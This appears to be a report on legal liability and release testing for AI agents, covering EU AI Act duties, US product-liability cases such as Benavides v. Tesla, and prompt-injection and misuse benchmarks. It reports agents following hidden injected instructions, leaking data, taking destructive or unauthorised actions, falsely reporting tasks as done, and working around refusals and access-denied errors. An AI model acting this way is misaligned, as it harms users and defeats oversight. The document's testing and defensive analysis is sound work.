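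Once a customer has taken over the role, the first provider is no longer the provider of that particular system under the Act, but it must still help the new provider comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Claims for compensation follow other law, including the EU Product Liability Directive.

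The first provider does not have to give this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2024 Act appears to have contained a similar exemption, whose wording mentioned only documentation, and the amended wording adds cooperation.

An effective exclusion therefore keeps the office agent out of the high-risk class and frees its maker from having to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer has to meet the high-risk requirements without the maker's documents or test access. This may deter careless use, but it leaves the duties with the customer, who knows less than the maker about how the agent fails. It also gives makers a reason to exclude every high-risk use, including those they could have usefully supported.

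However, the exclusion must first satisfy paragraph 12. If the maker states the exclusion only in its terms, the agent may have been high-risk from the start. In that case, a customer who uses the agent to screen applicants has not changed its purpose, and the maker remains the provider.

The amendment's exemption begins by saying that "this paragraph" does not apply, but that paragraph also contains the sentence releasing the first provider from its role. If the exemption were read literally, a careful provider would lose that release. The rest of the exemption refers only to cooperation and documentation, so lawmakers probably meant to remove only those duties.

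A lab that supplies only the model has a further duty under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It has no exemption for a lab that has "clearly specified" other uses. Since the amendment, breaches of either paragraph can also lead to fines.

### Duties that follow capability

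The Act treats models differently from systems. Under Article 3, a general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task well, however the lab brings it to market. Some of these models pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that comes from high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

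Labs that provide models with systemic risk must evaluate them, report incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. These duties apply whether the lab declares the model to be an agent or a chat assistant. A lab that releases such a model only for conversation must still assess what the model could do with tools.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how labs can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, its safety and security chapter requires a lab to identify systemic risks from the model's capabilities and from how those capabilities are likely to appear in use. Four risks are always on the list:

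- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over the model
- offensive cyber operations
- harmful manipulation

The lab must then run tests that bring out the model's abilities in practice, including when it is part of a larger system with tools or a harness. The tests must be open-ended enough to reveal unexpected abilities. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of testing a model as an agent that takes a series of actions toward a goal, instead of only grading its answers to single requests. For a cyber risk, that could mean asking the model to attack a practice network through a terminal, as well as to explain an attack.

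The lab uses the results, along with input from external evaluators, incident reports and models of how harm might occur, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It leaves a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the lab must restrict or withhold the release, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

A lab following the Code therefore can't evaluate a model with systemic risk through questions and answers alone, even if it declares that the model is intended for chat. The tests the Code requires address only systemic risks, so an agent could pass all of them and still make an ordinary mistake, such as cancelling the wrong subscription.

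The Code has limited legal effect. Recital 41 of the amending regulation states that labs can rely on an adequate code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but that codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. Under such a presumption, authorities presume a lab complies unless someone shows otherwise. The recital contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that following the Code gives this presumption. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards can provide it, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

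### The case for each approach

Rules based on purpose are easier to target. The Commission argues that a short list of high-risk uses keeps the duties proportionate and avoids burdening most systems unnecessarily. A firm that uses a powerful model to organize calendars does not have to meet the standards for recruitment software. Purpose also determines who is at risk. An unfair ranking can keep an applicant from getting a job even if the model is quite weak, and the duties for systemic risk would not apply to that model.

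The weakness is that the provider defines the system's purpose itself. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents with significant effects on people could fall outside the Act's core obligations, because an agent's use is hard to determine in advance. Paragraph 12 only partly solves this problem. The household-bills agent could lock a customer into an expensive contract, yet managing subscriptions is not a listed use, so even an honest declaration would leave the agent outside the high-risk class.

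Rules based on capability are harder to avoid through careful wording. They also let a lab fix some problems once, for everyone. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every integrator to add its own filter. But the lab cannot foresee every harness, and nobody can test a model's effect on job applicants without knowing how an employer will use it.

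The capability rules are a better safeguard than the purpose rules when a lab declares a model to be a chat assistant or an agent, because an integrator can turn a chat assistant into an agent by adding tools. The purpose rules are still needed for recruitment, lending and the other uses listed in the Act.

### Who supervises, and from when

The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole power to supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If a lab builds the office agent on its own model, the AI Office will judge whether the lab's exclusions are consistent, and it can demand explanations, inspect premises and impose fines. If an integrator builds a competing agent on the same lab's model, a national authority will normally judge the integrator's documents. The AI Office also supervises general-purpose models, so it could compare a lab's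 declaration for an agent with the lab's evaluation of the model.

An amendment has changed the dates in the original Act. It was signed on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It took effect on 27 July. The table shows the dates now in force, according to the amending regulation and the European Parliament's timeline.

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
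| 2 February 2025 | The general provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement of the rules already applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses such as recruitment, including Article 25 |
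| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including Article 25 |

If an office agent is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only after a significant change to its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. An agent that receives a new model or new tools every few months could lose the exemption quickly.

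## Listing the misuse and failures a lab should expect

The EU AI Act separates a system's intended purpose from its foreseeable misuse. US product liability law separates them less clearly. A designer has to plan for both the uses it promotes and the misuse it should expect, and a jury may decide years later what it should have expected. A lab therefore needs to list likely misuse and failures before release, and much of that list depends on whether it declares the system an agent or a chat assistant.

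### What a designer must anticipate

State courts make most US product liability law. Many consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement binds only the courts that adopt it.

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) defines the types of defect. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that a claimant must prove that a feasible alternative would have prevented the accident, not just criticise the design. Section 2(c) applies a similar test to instructions and warnings. Not every state requires proof of a feasible alternative. Steenson's (1998)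 *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* reports that claimants in Minnesota did not have to prove one as part of the basic case.

The Institute's comment m on section 2 limits liability to uses that a seller can reasonably be expected to foresee, so a seller need not guard against every conceivable abuse. But the seller must test the product reasonably before selling it. Courts may treat the seller as knowing whatever such tests would have revealed, so a lab can't shorten its list of expected misuse and failures by testing less.

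Comment p of the Restatement covers misuse and modification. According to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, a manufacturer must make its design and warnings safe for foreseeable misuse as well as for proper use. The article adds that misuse isn't a separate ground for suing but bears on whether the product is defective. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a student climbs the back of a chair to reach a shelf, and the top bar breaks. The chair's maker is not liable, because that use is too unreasonable to design for.

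Modification matters more than misuse for a lab that releases a model for chat. An integrator that gives the model a browser has modified it, and the lab can hardly call that modification unforeseeable if its own documentation explains how to connect tools.

Under Comment l, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Users may never see the warning, or may see it and have little reason to follow it. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

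Suppose the maker of the household-bills agent gives it full control of the customer's inbox and warns her that a prompt injection could make it forward her messages. The agent only needs to read the inbox, so read-only access would prevent the forwarding at almost no cost. The warning would not excuse the original design. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* notes that warnings are so cheap that leaving one out often looks negligent, but that too many can confuse users or dull their attention.

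### How promotion widens what is foreseeable

Ohio's Supreme Court considered the effect of advertising in *Leichtamer v. American Motors Corp.* (1981). Two passengers were seriously injured when a Jeep flipped end over end on a steep slope at an off-road recreation area. The driver's mistake caused the accident, but the passengers sued over the additional injuries they blamed on the roll bar, which gave way.

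American Motors argued that it had designed the roll bar for sideways rolls, but its television advertisements had shown Jeeps going up and down steep hills. The court upheld the verdict for the passengers, reasoning that advertising strongly shapes how safe consumers expect a product to be. It also upheld punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim, partly because the company had not tested whether the roll bar protected people in the kind of accident the passengers had. A lab that shows an agent negotiating a phone contract in its launch video should likewise test what happens when the negotiation goes wrong.

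*Benavides v. Tesla* raises the same issue for a product that acts under human supervision. In April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee was using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires an attentive driver.

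Tesla's manual stated that its Autosteer steering feature was intended only for highways and limited-access roads. But drivers could also turn it on elsewhere, including on the county road where McGee crashed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The claimants' experts argued that Tesla should have enforced its own limit, as Cadillac did with Super Cruise. The judge let a jury decide whether the lack of enforcement was a design defect.

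Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn, because everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. The judge considered the narrower question of whether it was obvious that drivers could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and found that reasonable people could disagree. The name "Autopilot" suggested more than the system could do, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed that cars using it were safer than human drivers. There was no evidence that McGee had seen or heard Musk's claims, but that didn't matter on this point because the test was what a reasonable consumer would find obvious. By the same reasoning, a court could consider a lab's launch post even if the user had never read it.

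According to the defence law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, one of the two main questions at trial was whether Tesla's public statements justified punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a partly staged 2016 commercial that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

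In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting the appeal argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding a safety feature that a reckless driver misused. They point out that restricting Autopilot by location was not industry custom in 2019. But a rival already enforced such a limit, so causation seems a better argument for Tesla than custom. The claimants' own experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway.

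Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by 5 December 2026. Until it rules, a lab should treat the verdict as a warning about setting limits on use without enforcing them, rather than as settled law.

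### One model under both modes

The table uses household bills as an example to list the misuse and failures a lab should expect from the same model as a chat assistant and as an agent. Six of the eight entries appear in both modes, though some take a different form when the model can act.

| Misuse or failure | As a chat assistant | As an agent | Both modes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Recommends withholding payment, and the customer loses her electricity | Recommends the same, or stops the payment itself | Yes |
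| Dependence | The user comes to rely on it for emotional support or stops checking its answers | The user also approves actions without reading them | Yes |
| False statements that someone relies on | Gives the wrong notice period | Reports a cancellation that never happened | Yes |
| Malicious tasks | Drafts a fraudulent demand for payment | Finds addresses and sends the demand to hundreds of people | Yes |
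| Prompt injection | Hidden text distorts a summary | Hidden text on a supplier's page makes it accept a more expensive contract | Yes, usually worse for an agent |
| Excess permissions | Does not arise without tools | Can send and delete emails when it only needs to read them | Agent only |
| Destructive or unauthorised actions | Does not arise without tools | Cancels the wrong account or deletes records | Agent only |
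| Harm to third parties | The user acts on bad advice about someone else | Cancels a flatmate's contract or floods a supplier with requests | Yes |

A lab that declares its product an agent still has to list the misuse and failures expected of a chat assistant, because customers read what the agent writes and may confide in it while it handles their bills. Dependence can have grave consequences in either use. OpenAI has pleaded misuse in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

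A lab that declares its model a chat assistant has to decide whether to include the entries marked "agent only". It can leave them out if it sells only a closed product with no tools. If it also sells the model through an API, it should expect integrators to add tools, and it should list the failures that would follow. It could then give integrators safe default permissions or decline to support certain tools.

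*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for the agent entries. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used six agents and tried to make them fail. The agents had access to email, a messaging service, file storage and a command line. Some obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions on their computers. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task that it had not completed.

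Not every attack worked, and one agent refused to help forge an email. Shapira and colleagues gave the agents unrestricted command-line access, so a product with tighter permissions might avoid some of these failures. The experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are, so a lab can use it to draft a first list but needs measured failure rates to decide which entries matter most.

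Each entry should also record why the lab expects the problem, how much harm it could do, and what design change would reduce it. For prompt injection, the maker of the household-bills agent might write:

- **Expected because:** the agent reads supplier websites and emails that strangers can write.
- **Likely harm:** it could accept an expensive contract or reveal the customer's address.
- **Design change:** the harness, rather than the model, holds every contract until the customer approves it.
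- **Remaining risk:** the customer may approve a bad contract because the agent's summary is misleading, so the approval screen should take the price and end date directly from the supplier's page.

### How precisely a lab must foresee the harm

No list can include every chain of events, so a court may have to decide how closely an entry must match what happened. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines this problem in US negligence law. Abungu expects claimants to describe the general type of risk, and developers to describe the exact events and argue that nobody could have predicted them.

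In his example, a hospital uses an agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The family can argue that misjudging urgency is a foreseeable error for a scheduling agent. The developer can reply that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data.

Foreseeability can matter at three stages of such a case. In most states, the judge considers it when deciding whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care. The jury considers it when deciding whether the developer was careless, and whether that carelessness was closely enough connected to the death to be its proximate cause.

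Abungu thinks the jury stages already treat both sides fairly. He worries about states such as New York, where he finds that judges examine duty in such detail that a claim can fail before a jury hears it. He proposes that in suits against developers, judges should treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" as foreseeable at the duty stage. (Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.) The developer could still persuade the jury that it took reasonable care or that the particular injury was unforeseeable.

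Abungu bases the proposal on two choices developers make: they use models that are hard to interpret because these perform better, and they let agents make decisions without human approval because this is useful. He argues that unpredictability they chose to accept should not excuse them from liability. The argument is more convincing about autonomy than about interpretability. A developer can add an approval step to an agent and still have a useful product, but the transparent alternatives he mentions, such as simple decision trees, could not do most of what people buy these agents to do.

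Two other legal scholars, Esper and Keating, object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage, because nobody can take precautions against unforeseeable harm. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that his rule might encourage general precautions such as more transparent designs. It would also let more injured people put their case to a jury.

This dispute is difficult when an agent attempts its task in an unexpected way. Shapira and colleagues studied an agent that was supposed to protect a secret in an email. It had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its email client completely, and it did not properly check that the secret was gone. Nobody was physically hurt, but someone could have been if the same client had also received alerts from a patient's heart monitor and a carer had missed one.

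The carer's family would describe the risk as an agent cutting off access to an account it controls, while the developer would describe it as an agent disabling an email client to keep a secret because it had no delete tool. If courts required foresight at the developer's level of detail, developers would escape liability for most harm that agents cause by unexpected routes, even though people buy agents partly for their ability to work out how to reach a goal. But the family's description could also be made too broad. "Agents sometimes cause harm" is true of every agent and wouldn't help a designer decide what to fix.

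A sensible middle course is to describe the risk in just enough detail to identify a precaution that would work. In this case, the entry would be "the agent disables a service that someone depends on", and the precaution would be to require approval before it disables anything, which would have worked whatever the agent's reason. A lab can therefore organise its list by actions and their effects, without trying to predict everything that might lead to them.

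Under Abungu's proposal, the claim would pass the duty stage because a malfunction led to a personal injury. The jury would then ask whether a careful developer would have required approval. On proximate cause, the developer could argue that lost messages were foreseeable but a missed medical alert was not. That defence would be weaker if the developer knew people used the agent with medical accounts. An unusual sequence of events does not always defeat a claim. Abungu cites *Bunting v. Hogsett*, in which the court held that a passenger's injury was foreseeable even though a collision had first sent a railway engine round a circular track and into a second crash.

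Developers will not always prefer a specific description of a danger. In *Benavides*, Tesla wanted the court to consider the general danger of distracted driving, because that danger was obvious and needed no warning. The judge instead considered the more specific danger of relying on Autopilot.

Abungu's proposal covers only negligence claims for personal injury. If an agent commits a customer to an expensive twelve-month contract, the proposal doesn't help her, because she has suffered pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without injury or property damage.

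### When a lab learns of off-label use

Doctors sometimes prescribe a medicine off-label, for a purpose the regulator has not approved. People similarly use AI products for purposes the lab did not intend. A use that the lab did not expect at launch becomes foreseeable once the lab learns of it.

Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025 for writing software. In January 2026 it launched Cowork, an agent for other kinds of work, and explained that people had quickly begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides coding. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, listed uses such as planning holidays, making slides, cleaning up email and cancelling subscriptions.

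From then on, Anthropic could not plausibly have called cancelling a subscription an unforeseeable use of Claude Code. A claimant might argue for an earlier date. Abungu explains that courts deciding whether a defendant was careless ask what it knew or should have known at the time. Usage data, support requests and public posts could help show when a lab should have noticed the new use.

Once a lab notices an undeclared use, it can support the use, restrict it or add safeguards. Anthropic supported non-coding work by building Cowork, and warned in the launch announcement that it could delete files and was exposed to prompt injection. This gives testers a declared use to work from. Non-coding work still belongs on the list for Claude Code, because some customers will keep using Claude Code for their email.

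Tesla's experience shows the danger of noticing misuse and doing little about it. In the three months McGee owned his car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often restored it by stopping, shifting into Park and then shifting back to Drive. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida listed as undisputed that Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not given McGee more training or significantly restricted his access. One of the claimants' experts suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced shutdowns.

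An agent's logs could show similar inattention. Suppose the household-bills agent asks a customer to approve 40 contract changes, and she accepts each within a second. The agent's declaration may still describe her as the supervisor, but the maker has good reason to believe she isn't reading the screens. The maker could group minor changes together and require her to enter the new price before accepting a major one.

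Under this rule, labs might be tempted to collect less information about how people use their products. Some will have good reason to, since agents handle private emails and accounts. But a lab can count broad categories of task without reading individual messages. Not knowing about a use is also a poor defence when reasonable testing or a search of public forums would have revealed it.

The list also needs a date, because Florida law judges a design by the technical knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce emphasises in its brief. That date is fixed for a 2019 car, but a lab that updates its agent every month arguably makes a new design decision each time, using what it learned from the previous version. The lab should therefore review the list with every update.

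### Whether to publish the list

A lab's lawyers may want to keep the list private. If a system card describes a risk, a claimant can use the card to show that the lab foresaw the harm. The card may also help identify a safer design. For example, future claimants can use OpenAI's safety scores for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without automatic review to argue against products that leave the review out.

Leaving a risk off the list protects a lab less than it might expect. Under comment m, a court may assume that the lab knew what reasonable testing would have shown. Claimants can also obtain internal documents during a lawsuit. The evidence in *Benavides* included Tesla's own surveys, in which many consumers mistakenly believed that Autopilot meant the car could drive itself. A lab that hid a known risk would be more exposed to punitive damages than one that disclosed it and took reasonable precautions.

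Disclosure can also shift some responsibility to informed users. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate. Many people who use an agent at home would understand its risks less well, so by Herbosch's argument disclosure would shift less responsibility to them.

Publishing a risk in a system card does not necessarily warn the people who face it. Tesla's manual contained several pages of warnings, but it was available only on the car's touchscreen, and the claimants argued that drivers had trouble finding it. In Florida, a person who never read a warning usually can't blame its wording for an injury, unless the manufacturer's failure prevented them from reading it. A customer could make a similar argument about a risk described only deep inside a long system card. The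 maker of the household-bills agent should therefore put the important warnings on the approval screen, where the customer decides.

A lab does not have to publish everything. For example, it can disclose that hidden text sometimes diverts its agent without printing an example that attackers could copy. It should be more careful about publishing a risk that it could easily fix but hasn't, because a warning then counts for little under comment l.

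If the lab rejects a safer design, it should record its reasons at the time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues, for example, that making Tesla's cars brake for hazards outside their lane could have caused them to brake for dangers that weren't there. A lab might similarly find that asking for approval before every click makes users stop reading the requests. A test run before release would support that explanation better than a lawyer's account after an accident.

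## Choosing the tests an agent release needs

A lab needs to test for each failure on its list or record why it didn't. To design a test, the lab chooses the agent's situation and task, what to score, and what counts as a pass. The score should come mainly from what changed in the accounts and files the agent could reach.

The table shows how the maker of the household-bills agent might test for six of the failures it expects.

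| Expected failure | Set-up | What the tester scores | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious task | The user asks the agent to send false payment demands to 200 people. | Messages sent, addresses collected and any other harmful step | The agent takes no harmful step, although it can do a similar honest job. |
| Prompt injection | Hidden text on a supplier's page orders the agent to accept a two-year contract. | Whether the account now has that contract, and whether the agent finished its real task | The attack fails in a stated number of attempts, and the customer still gets her result. |
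| Destructive action | The customer asks the agent to "tidy up" an account with one old contract and one she needs. | Which contracts remain | The contract she needs is still there. |
| Unauthorised action | A site refuses access to a flatmate's account, but a saved password would open it. | Any attempt to get in | The agent stops or asks. |
| Missing approval | The task ends with a click that binds the customer. | Whether the agent asks, waits for an answer and describes the contract correctly | The agent does all of these every time. |
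| Data leakage | The inbox holds medical letters as well as bills. | What the agent opens and what it sends | The supplier receives only what it needs. |

### Malicious tasks

AgentHarm is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for requests that an agent should refuse. According to Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, it tests whether people can jailbreak agents into completing harmful tasks with several steps, in categories such as fraud, cyber abuse and harassment. (Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model does something its training should make it refuse.)

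The number of steps in a test matters because a harmful job can begin with harmless steps. Looking up 200 addresses and writing a payment reminder are both ordinary office work, but an agent can combine them to commit fraud. A test that ends with the model's first reply would miss that.

An agent can also pass because it is incompetent. If it can't find the addresses, it never sends the demands, and the tester records no harm. The tester should also assign an honest version of the job, such as sending real invoices to 200 customers. If the agent fails at that too, passing the fraud test is weak evidence that it would refuse to commit fraud.

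OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scored the model's actions on harmful requests as well as its final response. The tests included ordinary chat conversations in which the user had connected outside services the model could operate. Labs that declare a release to be a chat assistant should do the same, since a model can carry out a harmful request through a connected service whatever the product's label.

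Refusal rates can get worse from one product to the next. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, down from the 98% that OpenAI measured for a version of Operator, its earlier browser agent. ChatGPT agent did better on other forbidden tasks, refusing 97% of those involving activities such as gambling and 98.5% of those that would invade someone's privacy.

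The choice of tests also depends on how the agent operates a computer. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model was more susceptible to misuse when it worked through a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would. In some cases it knowingly gave small amounts of help with developing chemical weapons. A lab therefore can't assume that a model that refuses a request in conversation will also refuse it when using a graphical interface.

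Anthropic tested a later model, Opus 5, for malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, and separately for running influence operations autonomously. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. That comparison helps only readers who know the other models' refusal rates.

### Prompt injection

Testers call a third party's hidden instructions an indirect attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the instructions of the company that runs the product. A chat assistant without tools mostly faces direct attacks, while an agent that reads suppliers' websites faces both regularly.

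AgentDojo is a benchmark for indirect attacks, which Baek and colleagues describe as testing injections against agents that run tools over untrusted data. A similar test for the household-bills agent would start with a legitimate task, such as comparing two electricity tariffs, and hide the attacker's instruction on one supplier's page. The tester would check separately whether the attacker got the contract and whether the customer got her comparison. Both checks are needed because an agent that refused to read any supplier's page would resist every such attack but fail to compare the tariffs.

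Scores vary greatly with the attacker's goal. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent, using its visual browser, disregarded irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases. It resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, but only 67% of attempts to steal data it first had to fetch. A version of Operator had resisted 75% of attempts of this last kind. Reporting only the average of ChatGPT agent's three scores, 80%, would hide the 67% score, which matters most to a customer with a connected inbox.

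Resistance has improved since then. OpenAI reports that in its automated tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. Resistance to indirect attacks was up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

Gray Swan, an outside firm that attacks AI systems to test them, used 1,810 selected indirect attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. It estimated that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios for a version of Astra with safeguards, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra result is less reassuring than OpenAI's 99.79% but doesn't contradict it. OpenAI used different attacks and averaged over individual attempts, while Gray Swan counted a scenario as a successful attack if any of the 15 attempts worked.

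Hidden instructions can also come from other agents. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. A lab whose agent exchanges messages with suppliers' agents needs this kind of test.

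The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's system card, that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A fair comparison between that 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% would need the same attacks and equivalent safeguards. The browser result also doesn't rule out a low success rate, because if attacks really succeeded in 2% of such scenarios, a lab would still see none succeed in 129 about 7% of the time.

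Some labs publish figures that are less useful. According to VentureBeat, Google's card for Gemini 3 gave relative improvements in resistance to prompt injection but no absolute attack success rates. A halved rate could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%, and a bank would treat those two products very differently.

### What repeated attempts reveal

In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic separates the results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The added safeguards are mainly classifiers, programs that look for injections and alert the model. The table gives the share of goals or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

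| Setting | Attempts | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, extended thinking | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Using a browser, standard thinking | 10 | 2.83% | 0.77% |
| Operating a screen, extended thinking | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Operating a screen, extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The same model withstood every attack while writing code but failed against most of the persistent attacks while operating a screen. That gap is wide enough to matter to an integrator, although the settings aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic used a different attacker for the browser test.

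The screen results also show why a single-attempt rate is not enough. Suppose that every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. Each attempt would then fail with probability 0.822, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

1 − 0.822ⁿ

The formula predicts 82.9% after nine attempts, 85.9% after ten, and almost exactly 100% after 200. Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200 attempts, slightly less than the formula predicts after eight.

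The attempts therefore did not all have the same, independent chance of success, most likely because some of the attacker's goals were harder than others. Some were achieved quickly and others never were. Suppose that 78.6% of the goals were vulnerable and the rest were impossible to achieve. To produce an average of 17.8%, an attempt on a vulnerable goal would have to succeed about 22.6% of the time. The attacker would then achieve about 73% of all goals within ten attempts, and the next 190 attempts would add only about 6 percentage points. But the real attacker learned from its failures, so its chances would have changed along the way.

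A lab that finds this pattern should check which goals the attacks failed to achieve. If the agent never sent money but often forwarded emails, the lab knows which permission to restrict. The lab should also publish the number of goals it tested. Anthropic's percentages for operating a screen, measured at 200 attempts, are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that it used only about 14 goals. In that case, 78.6% means 11 of 14, and one goal more or fewer would change the score by about 7 points.

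Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate by 46% when attackers had one attempt but by only 27% when they had 200. A lab that published only the single-attempt result would overstate how well its safeguards work against persistent attackers.

The number of attack attempts to test for depends on who can reach the agent. Someone who emails one customer may get a handful of chances, but Anthropic notes that an attack on a single public web page can reach every agent that reads it. Anthropic considers even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attack on a page that 10,000 agents read would succeed against about 100 of them.

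Anthropic thinks real attacks would probably succeed less often than these figures suggest, because Gray Swan had optimised the attacker against Claude and the simplified scenario meant the agent could always find the injection. But a test that is too easy can mislead a lab more than one that is too hard. An older version of the same attacker had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts. When a model reaches a perfect score, the lab should try a stronger attacker before declaring the problem solved.

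### Destructive and unauthorised actions

An agent can delete the wrong thing even when no one is attacking it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of ordinary requests that can lead a coding agent to destroy work permanently. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task.

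OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it didn't undo them. OpenAI then built a test of whether the model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The test addresses a failure that OpenAI had seen. But the training and the test involve much the same situation, so a model could learn to protect a user's edits and still delete a database that it mistook for a spare copy.

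Labs can reduce this problem by writing some tests after training ends, as OpenAI did for Astra. One test starts just after the automatic reviewer has refused an action. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In a second test, the agent meets a warning in the environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, but 19% would be a worrying rate for an agent that holds a customer's passwords.

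A broader test for the Astra card places agents in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task can be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when the agent must pause for the user's approval. The table shows how often each kind of harmful outcome occurred.

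| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
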